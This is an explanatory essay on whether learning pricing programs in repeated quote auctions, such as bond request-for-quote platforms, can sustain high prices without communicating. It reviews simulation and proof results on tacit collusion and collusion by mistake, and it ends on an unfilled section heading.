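# Can learning pricing agents in repeated quote auctions collude without communicating?

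## Quote auctions and collusion without communication

In a repeated quote auction, the same sellers quote prices to one buyer after another, and the best quote wins each trade. Banks sell corporate bonds to pension funds this way, building firms compete for public contracts this way, and power plants sell electricity to the grid in a similar way. In some of these markets, programs now choose the quotes, and some of those programs learn by trial and error. They try prices, record the profits, and return to the prices that were most profitable. The concern is that several such programs, each working only for its own seller, could end up charging more than competition would allow, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. Economists call any price above the competitive level supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

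### One request on a bond platform

A company usually has one stock but often dozens of bonds, with different maturities and coupons, and many of them rarely trade. *The behavior of dealers and clients on the European corporate bond market* (Fermanian, Guéant and Pu, 2015) cites figures showing that 38% of the 37,000 bonds in the US trade-reporting system did not trade even once in 2012. Because a buyer and a seller of the same bond rarely turn up at the same moment, a client such as a fund or an insurer goes to dealers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at prices they quote. According to *Bond Market Making with a Hit-Ratio Target* (2026), most corporate bonds still trade this way, with the client asking a small panel of dealers for quotes and, if it trades at all, usually taking the best one.

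Fermanian and colleagues studied requests for quotes that the bank BNP Paribas received on Bloomberg's platform in 2014 and 2015.

1. The client looks at the prices that dealers stream for the bond. These are indications, and no dealer has to honour them.
2. The client picks up to six dealers and sends all of them the same request for quote (RFQ), with the bond, the amount and whether it wants to buy or sell.
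3. Each dealer can answer with a binding price. It knows who the client is and how many dealers got the request, but it does not see what the others quote. It sees only a composite price, which the platform builds from some of the best streamed prices.
4. The answers reach the client one by one. The client can trade with the best dealer at any time, or with nobody.
5. Each dealer that answered learns whether the client traded, and the winner usually learns the second-best quote, known as the cover price.

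Suppose the client wants to buy, and three dealers quote half-spreads (the distance of a quote from the bond's reference value) of 4, 5 and 7 cents. The client buys from the dealer quoting 4 cents. Marín, Ardanza-Trevijano and Sabio (2025), in *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms*, list what each dealer then knows. The winner sees the status "done" and a cover price of 5 cents, so it learns that it could have charged almost a cent more. The dealer at 5 cents sees "covered", which tells it that it came second but not that the winning quote was 4. The dealer at 7 cents learns only that the client traded elsewhere. If the client had walked away, all three would have seen "passed", which may mean that the quotes were too high or that the client only wanted to find out the price.

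On some platforms, dealers who lose a request cannot tell whether the client traded with a rival or did not trade at all. If such a dealer starts losing requests, a rival may have cut its price, or several clients in a row may never have meant to buy.

US rules for swaps (contracts to exchange streams of payments) make competition part of the definition of a request-for-quote (RFQ) system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires such a system to send each request to at least three market participants.

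Other markets work the same way. In procurement, a public authority invites tenders for successive stretches of road, the lowest tender wins, and the same few contractors compete each time. In electricity, generators submit offers for each delivery period, and the operator accepts the cheapest until supply covers demand. In online advertising, the bidders are buyers. Advertisers bid for space on a web page and the highest bid wins, so colluding bidders would push the price down. Learning programs are used there too, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) lists display advertising among the markets where researchers have looked for algorithmic collusion.

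These markets differ in rules that can seem like technical details. A quote is sealed if rival sellers cannot see it when they choose their own, even if the venue discloses it afterwards. Time priority means that the earliest of several equal quotes trades first. Most electronic exchanges rank quotes by price and use time priority to break ties. A batch auction collects orders over an interval and clears them together, usually at one price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval therefore brings no advantage.

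### Two sellers and a client who pays up to 10

In a small example, a client arrives each round, wanting one unit and willing to pay up to 10. Two sellers can each supply it at a cost of 6. They quote whole-number prices, the lower quote wins, and the sellers split the trade if their quotes are equal.

Suppose first that the sellers meet only once. If both quote 10, they share a profit of 4 and earn 2 each. But a seller that quotes 9 against a rival's 10 takes the whole trade and earns 3. If both quote 9, they earn 1.5 each, and either can again gain by quoting 8, which earns 2.

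| Both sellers quote | Each earns | A seller that undercuts by 1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |

At 8, sellers no longer have a reason to undercut, because undercutting earns exactly what sharing does. Economists call a set of quotes a one-shot Nash equilibrium if no seller can gain by changing its own quote alone. Here, both sellers quoting 8, both quoting 7 and both quoting 6 are all equilibria. There is more than one because of the tick, the smallest allowed step between two prices. For any tick, the stable quotes are cost, cost plus one tick and cost plus two ticks, so with ticks of one cent, two sellers that meet once cannot hold the price above 6.02. When sellers can undercut by as little as they like, the price falls to cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the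 European Commission, starts from this textbook result. The natural competitive benchmark in the example (the price that fully informed sellers would charge if they met only once) is therefore 6, with zero profit. With such a coarse tick, though, a price of 7 or 8 needs no special explanation.

Now let the same two sellers meet round after round. Suppose each follows a simple rule: quote 10 as long as both have always quoted 10, and after any other quote go to 6 and stay there. Write δ for the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that sticks to 10 earns 2 in every round, which is worth

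$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

A seller that undercuts earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. A seller that keeps its price at 10 earns 2 every round, which is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. So the high price holds whenever a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third of the same payoff now.

The threat also has to be believable, because sellers might not carry out a punishment that hurts them. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the loss from retaliation be large enough to deter a cut, and that retaliating be in the sellers' interest once a cut has happened. The threat in the rule above is believable because once both sellers quote 6, neither can do better by changing its quote alone.

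The Commission report gives a general formula for n sellers who can undercut by a tiny amount, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two sellers. The threshold in the example is only one third because the tick is coarse, so a price cutter gets 3 instead of the almost 4 it would get with a finer tick. More competitors make the high price harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share to lose by cutting. In the example, three sellers need δ ≥ 5/9, and four need 2/3. A milder punishment also raises the threshold. If two sellers fall back only to 8 after a cut, where each still earns 1, δ must be at least 1/2.

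Impatience therefore rarely stops dealers from colluding. If δ reflects only the interest rate between rounds, the two sellers in the example could sustain the price of 10 unless that rate exceeded 200% per round, and a bond dealer may get its next request within minutes.

The condition shows that a price of 10 *can* last, not that it will. Two sellers who quote 6 in every round are also in equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a given industry will reach. The arithmetic also doesn't explain how a seller notices the cut. This is easy in the example because the client always buys, so a seller that quotes 10 and sells nothing knows that its rival quoted less. It is not easy on a bond platform, where clients sometimes don't trade and winning quotes are undisclosed.

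To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers put profits on a common scale. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the best-known experiment with learning sellers in a simulated market, use the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller once learning has settled, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive benchmark and $\pi^M$ is the profit when the sellers price like a single monopolist. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the example $\pi^N$ is 0 and $\pi^M$ is 2, so common quotes of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 give profit gains of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

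A coarse tick can inflate the score. Two sellers who both quote 8 score 0.5, even though neither would gain by cutting its price if they never met again. Calvano and colleagues have a smaller version of this problem. On their price grid, rounding the competitive price up to the next allowed price would produce a profit gain of about 12%.

### Three ways to arrive at 10

The profit gain measures how high profits are, but not why they are high. If an investigator finds both sellers quoting 10 in every round, at least three explanations fit.

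The oldest form of collusion is explicit. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates it with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and consider raising their prices together. In the example, the sellers phone each other and agree on a price of 10.

Under tacit collusion, each seller quotes 10 because it expects a cut to 9 to bring the price down to 6, as in the rule above. The OECD definition, which Bichler and colleagues quote, describes firms that keep prices up without an agreement by recognising "their mutual interdependence". The word "collusion" is misleading because the sellers need not have communicated, and Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that lawyers would do better to call it tacit coordination. Economists do require a punishment for price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) write in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*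 that a punishment scheme must prescribe a path of prices, respond to departures from that path, and make departing unprofitable.

Collusion by mistake involves no punishment. Both programs quote 10, and if one cut its price to 9, the other would stay at 10, at least for a good while. The price cutter would earn 3 a round instead of 2, but it never learns this. Calvano and colleagues trace the phrase to earlier work on revenue-management software, which prices hotel rooms and airline seats. Such software may ignore competitors when it estimates demand, and so underestimate how many customers a lower price would bring. For learning programs, the usual cause is too little experimenting. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) offer evidence that insufficient exploration can produce profits that look collusive, and that more sophisticated algorithms might make a market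 more competitive.

Terms vary between papers. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the common labels "genuine" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment and "spurious" for high prices that persist because the algorithms never found the profitable undercut. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists at least three phenomena called algorithmic collusion: sellers who estimate demand as if they had no rival, programs that learn to reward and punish, and programs without memory that drift into high prices together. In the sense used here, the first and third are collusion by mistake.

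These differences can decide a court case because current law prohibits agreements to collude but leaves tacit collusion legal, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) summarises it. They matter much less to the client, which pays 10 whichever explanation is true.

It might still care about how long the price lasts. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm that optimises very badly, so antitrust authorities should worry little about high prices caused by such failures and more about high prices set by programs that optimise well. This seems only half right. A seller that earns 2 a round in a market where competition would leave it nothing would think its program was working well. It would complain only if it knew that quoting 9 earns 3, which its program failed to learn.

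A deviation test can help distinguish tacit collusion from a mistake. If two trained programs both quote 10, the test forces one to quote 9 and records how the other responds. A rival that drops to 6 and later returns to 10 appears to be punishing the deviation, while a rival that stays at 10 is not. Calvano and colleagues saw price wars of the first kind and interpreted them as punishment. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of trained programs with learning switched off, the rival usually cut its price after a forced price *increase* as well, and the best planned deviation raised the deviator's profit by 17.5% on average. So a program can cut its price after being undercut and still fail to make undercutting unprofitable, as an effective punishment would.

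### How a pricing program learns

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates sit in a table. Each row is a state, meaning whatever the program knows when it has to act, and each column is an action, here a price. After quoting price *a* in state *s*, the program sees its profit $\pi_t$ and the next state *s′*, and it changes a single cell of the table:

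$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right].$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the term in brackets, which is this round's profit plus δ times the best estimate available from the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The rule has no term for a rival, an agreement or a fair price.

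A program that always chose the price with the highest estimated payoff would never correct a wrong estimate. It therefore needs to explore, which means trying prices that do not look best to learn their payoffs. In the simplest version, the program picks a random price with probability ε and the price with the highest estimate otherwise. Calvano and colleagues start with purely random quotes and let ε shrink towards zero over the rounds. Exploration costs money while it lasts, and it also makes learning harder for the rival because the market keeps changing.

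The running example shows how a mistake can survive all this. Take a program with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 whose table has only one row, and let its rival quote 10 in every round. If the program has been quoting 10 for a long time, its estimate for 10 has settled at 20, the value of earning 2 for ever. Suppose its estimate for 9 is 18, a leftover from early rounds in which the rival still quoted at random and often went lower. Now the program happens to explore 9. It wins the whole trade, earns 3, and updates:

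$$0.9 \times 18 + 0.1 \times (3 + 0.9 \times 20) = 18.3.$$

That is still below 20, so the program goes back to 10 even though 9 just earned more. It takes eleven such trials to lift the estimate for 9 above 20. With an exploration rate of 1%, spread evenly over the five prices from 6 to 10, the program tries 9 about once in 500 rounds, so eleven trials take some 5,500 rounds. If exploration ends sooner, the price stays at 10 permanently, and two programs stuck there look like a cartel from outside.

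The choice of state also matters. A program that remembers the last round's quotes has a row for every pair of prices. With the 5 prices in the example, that makes 25 rows and 125 estimates, compared with 5 estimates for a program without memory. With the 15 prices in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, it makes 3,375 estimates. The larger table takes longer to fill because the program updates one cell at a time. But memory makes it possible for the program to learn to punish a rival's price cut. The table has a row for "I quoted 10 and my rival quoted 9", and if the highest estimate in that row is for a quote of 6, the program will respond to the cut with a price war.

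A program without memory cannot store such a rule. Its quotes may fall after a rival's cut, as its estimate for 10 drops round by round, but it cannot have a punishment planned in advance. High prices among programs without memory are therefore weak evidence of collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which short-sighted programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could punish, and they take this as a sign of failed learning. Their own programs without memory ended up close to competitive prices. Because the results differed between these two simulated markets, any general rule about programs without memory would need to be tested before being applied to a bond platform.

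Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, under known conditions. With two learners, each is part of the other's environment, and no general result guarantees that their strategies converge, let alone to an equilibrium. Researchers therefore mostly run the programs and observe what happens.

Two features specific to quote auctions bear on this. One is that dealers get little information. The bond platforms that Marín and colleagues describe do not disclose the winning quote, so a losing dealer could not fill in the row "my rival quoted 9". It could at best store something like "I quoted 10 and lost".

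The other is timing. Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that change their prices at random moments, and varied how often those moments coincided. Programs without memory colluded only when they mostly updated together. Programs that saw the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing, while those that saw only its average price since their own last update again needed many of their updates to coincide. These sellers posted prices to a steady stream of customers, so applying the result to quote auctions is a guess. If it does apply, it is a concern for RFQs, where every dealer on the panel chooses a price for the same trade at nearly the same moment. The main irregularity comes from the panel, because the client picks its dealers afresh for each request and two given dealers will not meet every time.

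## Two Q-learning sellers in a repeated pricing game

Most of this debate stems from an experiment by Calvano and colleagues. They simulated two sellers that post prices simultaneously in every round for similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee. The cheaper seller gains customers without winning all of them, and both sellers see the previous round's prices. In a quote auction on a bond platform, by contrast, the losing dealer sells nothing and often never learns the winning price.

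### The market and the programs

In each round, seller *i* sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is seller $i$'s price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product, and $a_0$ sets how attractive it is to buy nothing. The parameter μ measures how different buyers find the products. As μ approaches zero, the cheapest seller takes the whole market, as in a quote auction.

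In the baseline, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to supply, μ is 1/4 and $a_0$ is 0. Two fully informed sellers that met once would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. If one seller charges 1.92, the other maximizes its profit for that round by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.41. Undercutting therefore raises profit by about a fifth, compared with half when two sellers both quoted 10 and one moved to 9.

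The programs choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, remember one round, and discount the future with δ = 0.95. Their tables start with the value each price would have against a rival who chooses at random. In round *t* a program picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so exploration fades over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, that probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 13% after 500,000. The programs visit each cell of the table about 20 times through random exploration alone.

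Each session ran until neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. This took from 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how long exploration lasted. Calvano and colleagues tested 100 learning rates combined with 100 rates at which exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination.

The profit gain lay between 70% and 90% across all these settings, and averaged 85% in the main one. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicated the experiment, the average price settled only about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Profit changes little near its peak, so at this demand such a price brings a profit gain of about 86%. Both programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In other sessions, they settled on two different prices or cycled between prices.

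Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, small or larger swings | 80% or 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Identical products (μ = 0) | above 77% |
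| 100 allowed prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The result for identical products matters most for quote auctions, where the seller with the best price also wins all the business. It suggests that the high prices do not depend on loyal customers. The result for entry and exit suggests that collusion may be harder to sustain in quote auctions. The third party in that experiment stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time, yet its entry and exit still made price cuts profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. A client that picks new dealers for every request changes the market far more often.

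The profit gain fell with more sellers partly because the same amount of exploration had to cover a larger Q-table. Each seller's table has 3,375 estimates with two sellers, about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore longer, the profit gain rose again to about 75%.

### The forced price cut

In their deviation test, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to charge, for one round, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. The rival cut its price in the next round. Both then raised their prices back to the earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small.

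The price cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Across the different learning settings, harsher responses went with higher profit gains (a correlation of 0.76). Calvano and colleagues found that in about half the sessions, each program played a best response to the other in the states that actually occurred. The average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. The programs did less well in states that never came up, and they almost never played optimally in every state.

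This is good evidence that the obvious price cut does not pay. The dispute is over whether the rival's response is a punishment.

### Sellers that move in turn

Real pricing programs rarely change prices at the same instant, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, with each price lasting two rounds. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply. The cheaper seller takes the whole market and sells 1 − *p* units at price *p*, and sellers with equal prices share the market. Joint profit is highest when both charge 0.5, which earns each seller 0.125 a round.

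Each program in this market observes only its rival's current price. It needs no memory to react to a price cut, because the cut is still in force when its turn comes. To account for this turn-taking, the learning rule's new estimate adds this round's profit, the next round's discounted profit with the program's own price unchanged, and the best estimate for the program's next turn.

With seven allowed prices, 667 of 1,000 runs of 500,000 rounds ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of these reached the maximum joint profit. Because sellers that move in turn can do better than pricing at cost, Klein based the competitive level on a cycle of gradual undercutting, which gives each seller an average profit of 0.061. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in the 241 runs, prices spiralled down, then jumped back to 0.5 after a few rounds. The seller that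 made the cut lost overall.

With a finer tick, giving 25 allowed prices, almost no run ended in equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one program raised its price sharply and the descent started again. The same program always lost profit by raising its price, while its rival benefited from the higher prices. Average profits still stayed above the competitive level. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added random costs to Klein's market and again found profits above the competitive level, but once costs were uncertain enough, only price wars remained.

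Klein suggests that collusion in this market would disappear if sellers had to update at the same time and could not use past prices, because no program could then punish a price cut. But prices might stay high, because the programs without memory that Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos simulated reached high prices only when they mostly updated at the same time.

### Does the return to high prices show punishment?

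Calvano and colleagues and their critics partly disagree about how to interpret the same result. In 92% of the original sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from any of the 225 possible starting points. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after a price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 89% of their 1,024 pairs, but concluded that it shows very little about what the programs have learned. If prices return to the same level from every starting point, they will also recover from a forced cut, whatever the programs have learned about cuts. Even pairs of programs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier price in 70% of trials, although they took almost three times as long.

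Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this. They found that after a small forced price cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering, and they argue that a system simply returning to its usual prices would not do that. But the programs start from low prices after almost any disturbance, including a price increase, so the dip is not specific to undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the trained programs with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price forever. A program that had learned that price cuts bring retaliation should not have undercut this rival, but 77% of the 2,048 programs did so within four rounds. The programs' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule, since a hand-written one fits in a table of the same size.

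Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best deviation gains 17.5%, far more than the 0.2% loss from imperfect play. On their reading, the 0.2% measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old strategy, while the 17.5% comes from a full plan that anticipates the rival's reactions and may keep deviating. They confirm that a single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%, although five pairs is a small sample. The high prices are therefore vulnerable to a seller that plans around its rival's reactions.

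Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raise a more basic objection in *Artificial Collusion*. After examining how the algorithm works, they conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm trying to maximise its profit. They also note that the competitors in these simulations are committed to the same algorithm. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues further show that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishments can produce the pattern of price cut, response and recovery. A full check would have to cover every possible deviation, which den Boer and colleagues did for a market with two prices.

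### Which payoffs the program updates

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, call this asynchronous learning and compare it with synchronous learning, in which the program also works out what every other price would have earned in the same round. In their simple market, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs also changed their prices significantly.

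The program stuck at 10 tried 9 so rarely that it needed about 5,500 rounds to learn that undercutting was more profitable. With synchronous learning, it would have calculated in every round that a quote of 9 would have earned 3, and it would have switched to 9 after eleven rounds.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023) develops the same comparison. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, the competitive result holds for programs that give no weight to future profits. Future punishment cannot deter such programs, so if they charge high prices, they are making a mistake.

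Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the critics had studied a different kind of exploration. A program can explore at random or mechanically. It explores mechanically if every estimate in its table starts far too high. Each price it tries then earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another and works through the list without any random choices. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous programs with random exploration learn genuine collusion, and they consider high prices caused by inflated starting estimates spurious.

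This reply seems fair within its limits, but it also applies to their own first paper. In that paper, programs with high starting estimates and no random exploration learned to collude "almost perfectly", the best score of any starting table. So a high profit gain is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

Synchronous updating requires information that sellers may not have. A shop would need a model of its customers to know what a lower price would have earned. A bond dealer that wins a request and sees the cover price gets some of this information without a model, while a dealer that loses usually does not.

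### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which the paper argues could be due to imperfect exploration rather than clever strategy. It also found that a regulator could improve market outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening during learning. Klein describes one such intervention, which adds a program that maximises consumer or social welfare.

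Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study pricing programs that lack the information needed to punish a rival. Each program is a bandit, which stores only its average past profit from each action. It has no record of a rival's prices and no information that a rival exists. Two of these programs repeatedly choose between a high price and a low one. If both charge the high price, each earns β (here a profit, not the exploration rate above). If both charge the low price, each earns a smaller profit γ. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The choice between quotes of 10 and 9 in the earlier example fits this pattern, with β = 2/3 and γ = 1/2.

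What a program believes depends on how often the two happen to act alike. Let $\xi_H$ be the share of its high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and $\xi_L$ the same share for the low price. Its average profit is $\beta\xi_H$ at the high price and $1-(1-\gamma)\xi_L$ at the low price. The high price therefore looks better when

$$\beta\,\xi_H + (1-\gamma)\,\xi_L > 1.$$

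If the rival's choices are unrelated to the program's own, $\xi_L$ equals $1-\xi_H$. The left side is then an average of β and 1 − γ, both below 1, so the low price always looks better. The high price can look better only if the two programs tend to choose the same price at the same time. In the example with 10 and 9, even if the rival always charged 9 when the program did, it would also have to match more than three quarters of the program's quotes of 10.

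How much coincidence occurs depends on the way the programs explore.

- Programs that explore at a constant rate for ever always end up at the low price in the long run.
- Programs that choose at random for a fixed period and then commit to the better average end up at the high price with a probability of 25% if the period is one round. That probability falls exponentially as the period gets longer.
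- Programs whose exploration fades can go either way. The high price is likely when γ is less than about a quarter of β. Both programs first learn to charge the low price, and charging it together makes it look poor.
- Identical programs with no randomness at all always end up at the high price. Given the same history, they make the same choice in every round, so neither ever sees what undercutting earns.

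The last result does not depend on perfect symmetry. Douglas and colleagues simulated programs that use a common method, adding a bonus to actions they have tried less often. When the two programs had different bonus settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended at the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games did. In a separate simulated market with 100 prices and smooth demand, programs with constant exploration charged close to the competitive price of 3, while identical programs without randomness charged 10, the highest price allowed. Random noise in demand made the identical programs charge less.

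Constant exploration may prevent collusion. Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion. But a program that explores at a constant rate keeps losing money on prices it has already learned are bad. A seller therefore has good reason to let exploration fade, and high prices can survive when it does.

More exploration also goes with opposite outcomes under the two mechanisms. For the programs that explore and then commit, a longer trial makes high prices less likely. For the programs with memory in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, extensive exploration went with the largest profit gains, up to a point. This is one of the better arguments that the programs with memory were learning something about each other, and not just failing to notice that a lower price would earn more.

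### A proof that high prices can lock in

Simulations can show that high prices occur but are less good at showing why they persist. *Learning to Charge More*, by Chica, Guo and Lerman, addresses this question with a proof. In its model, any number of sellers choose from a finite list of prices and remember the last round. Until a deadline, each seller draws its price at random, with higher probabilities for prices with higher estimated values. After the deadline, it always charges the price with the highest estimated value.

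Take a common price $p^C$ that earns every seller more than the competitive price does. All sellers will charge $p^C$ in every round after the deadline if two conditions hold for each of them:

1. The estimate for $p^C$ is the highest, both in the state left by the last exploratory round and in the state where everyone has just charged $p^C$.
2. In the state where everyone has just charged $p^C$, no other price has an estimate above $\pi(p^C)/(1-\delta)$, which is the value of earning the profit at $p^C$ for ever.

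The only other condition is that the sellers never stop updating. The stuck program meets both conditions, because its estimate for 9 is 18 and earning 2 forever is worth 20. No round after the deadline changes the estimate for 9. Neither condition requires undercutting to be unprofitable in the actual market.

The proof also covers how sellers might come to meet both conditions. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, so that no price has an advantage. With some positive probability, all sellers draw $p^C$ in every exploratory round, and both conditions then hold at the deadline. For two sellers with 15 prices, the guaranteed probability is at most 1 in 50,625. The true probability of lock-in may be much larger, since the bound counts only one of many routes, but the theorem does not give it. By the same argument, sellers can also lock in the competitive price, so the outcome depends on early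 luck.

The result also holds if exploration fades fast enough, as it did for Calvano and colleagues, rather than stopping at a deadline. Chica, Guo and Lerman show that some final tables contain a rule to return to the competitive price after any deviation, and that this rule is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. Other tables prescribe $p^C$ whatever happens, which is generally not an equilibrium. Both kinds of table produce the same constant price, so an observer could not tell them apart without forcing a deviation.

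### Both mechanisms in one market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both punishment and faulty learning in the same simulated financial market. Their Q-learning programs choose how much to buy or sell instead of quoting prices. Each plays an informed speculator, which knows something about an asset's value that the rest of the market does not. Large orders push the price towards that value and leave less profit for all the speculators, so collusion means trading too cautiously. The speculators see the price but not one another's orders. The price also moves with the orders of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

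In some of these markets, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. They traded cautiously while the price stayed within its normal range and aggressively after it moved too far, which punished anyone who had placed a large order. This strategy works only if the price reveals what rivals are doing. It appeared only where there was little noise trading and where prices reflected little of the speculators' information.

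Where there was more noise, or where prices were more efficient, the programs still earned more than they would under competition, but for another reason. If a program tries a large order just as the noise traders push the price against it, it loses money, lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so the estimate never recovers. If it is lucky instead, it places the order again, and later rounds correct the overestimate. This bias affects large orders more because their profits vary more, so the programs discard good aggressive strategies too early. They all end up trading cautiously, although none of them is deterring the others.

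If this carries over to quoting, which explanation is more likely depends on noise. A dealer whose clients often walk away for their own reasons gets a noisy signal about its rivals, which would make biased learning a more likely explanation than punishment. This is only an inference, because the speculators in the simulation never quote prices to clients.

### Faster and different algorithms

A deep Q-network replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, so one experience adjusts the estimates for many similar situations instead of a single cell. A literature review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes experiments in which these programs learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning programs but ended with slightly lower profits. When a deep Q-network met an ordinary Q-learning program, it exploited its opponent instead of colluding with it.

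*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests algorithms more advanced than Q-learning in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. In a subset of runs, they learned collusive prices much faster, and each algorithm was playing a best response to the other. The paper also explains why a long period of random pricing does little to help algorithms learn to collude. A rival that prices at random cannot punish, so a collusive strategy is never the best response to it. An algorithm can learn punishment only once its rival has begun to respond.

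Results are less worrying for online optimisation algorithms, which adjust the price step by step based on past profits. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds that many of them settle at the competitive price in standard pricing games. It uses "algorithmic collusion" to mean any price above the competitive level, with or without punishment.

### From the simulation to deployed systems

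The most obvious obstacle is the number of rounds. At the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, or about 35 years for a dealer that receives a request every five minutes of an eight-hour trading day. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, and Calvano and colleagues expect fast electronic markets to produce millions of interactions within days or even hours. But costs, customers and competitors would change over any of these periods, and the simulation kept them mostly fixed.

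A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but what the program learns there seems to work only with the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with partners from other sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which still means thousands of rounds at live prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and the price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. They also cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which high prices survived a change of partner when each program was given only its own last price. That is closer to what a losing bond dealer knows, so it would be rash to assume that limited information protects clients.

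Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is important in commercial pricing, and Klein presents it only as a proof of concept.

Learned punishment therefore looks hard to carry over to deployed systems, at least in the form these experiments produced. It took very long training and a stable partner, and it still may not have been a real deterrent. Collusion by mistake needs much less. Douglas and colleagues produced it within 10,000 rounds using programs that did not know they had a rival, and short trials made it more likely. A firm that loses money on every bad price it tries has reason to keep its trials short. The risk would be greatest where competing sellers use similar software and rarely test a lower price. Collusion by mistake should also be easier to end, because one seller that tests the lower price for long enough will find it more profitable.

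## Dealer programs answering requests for quotes

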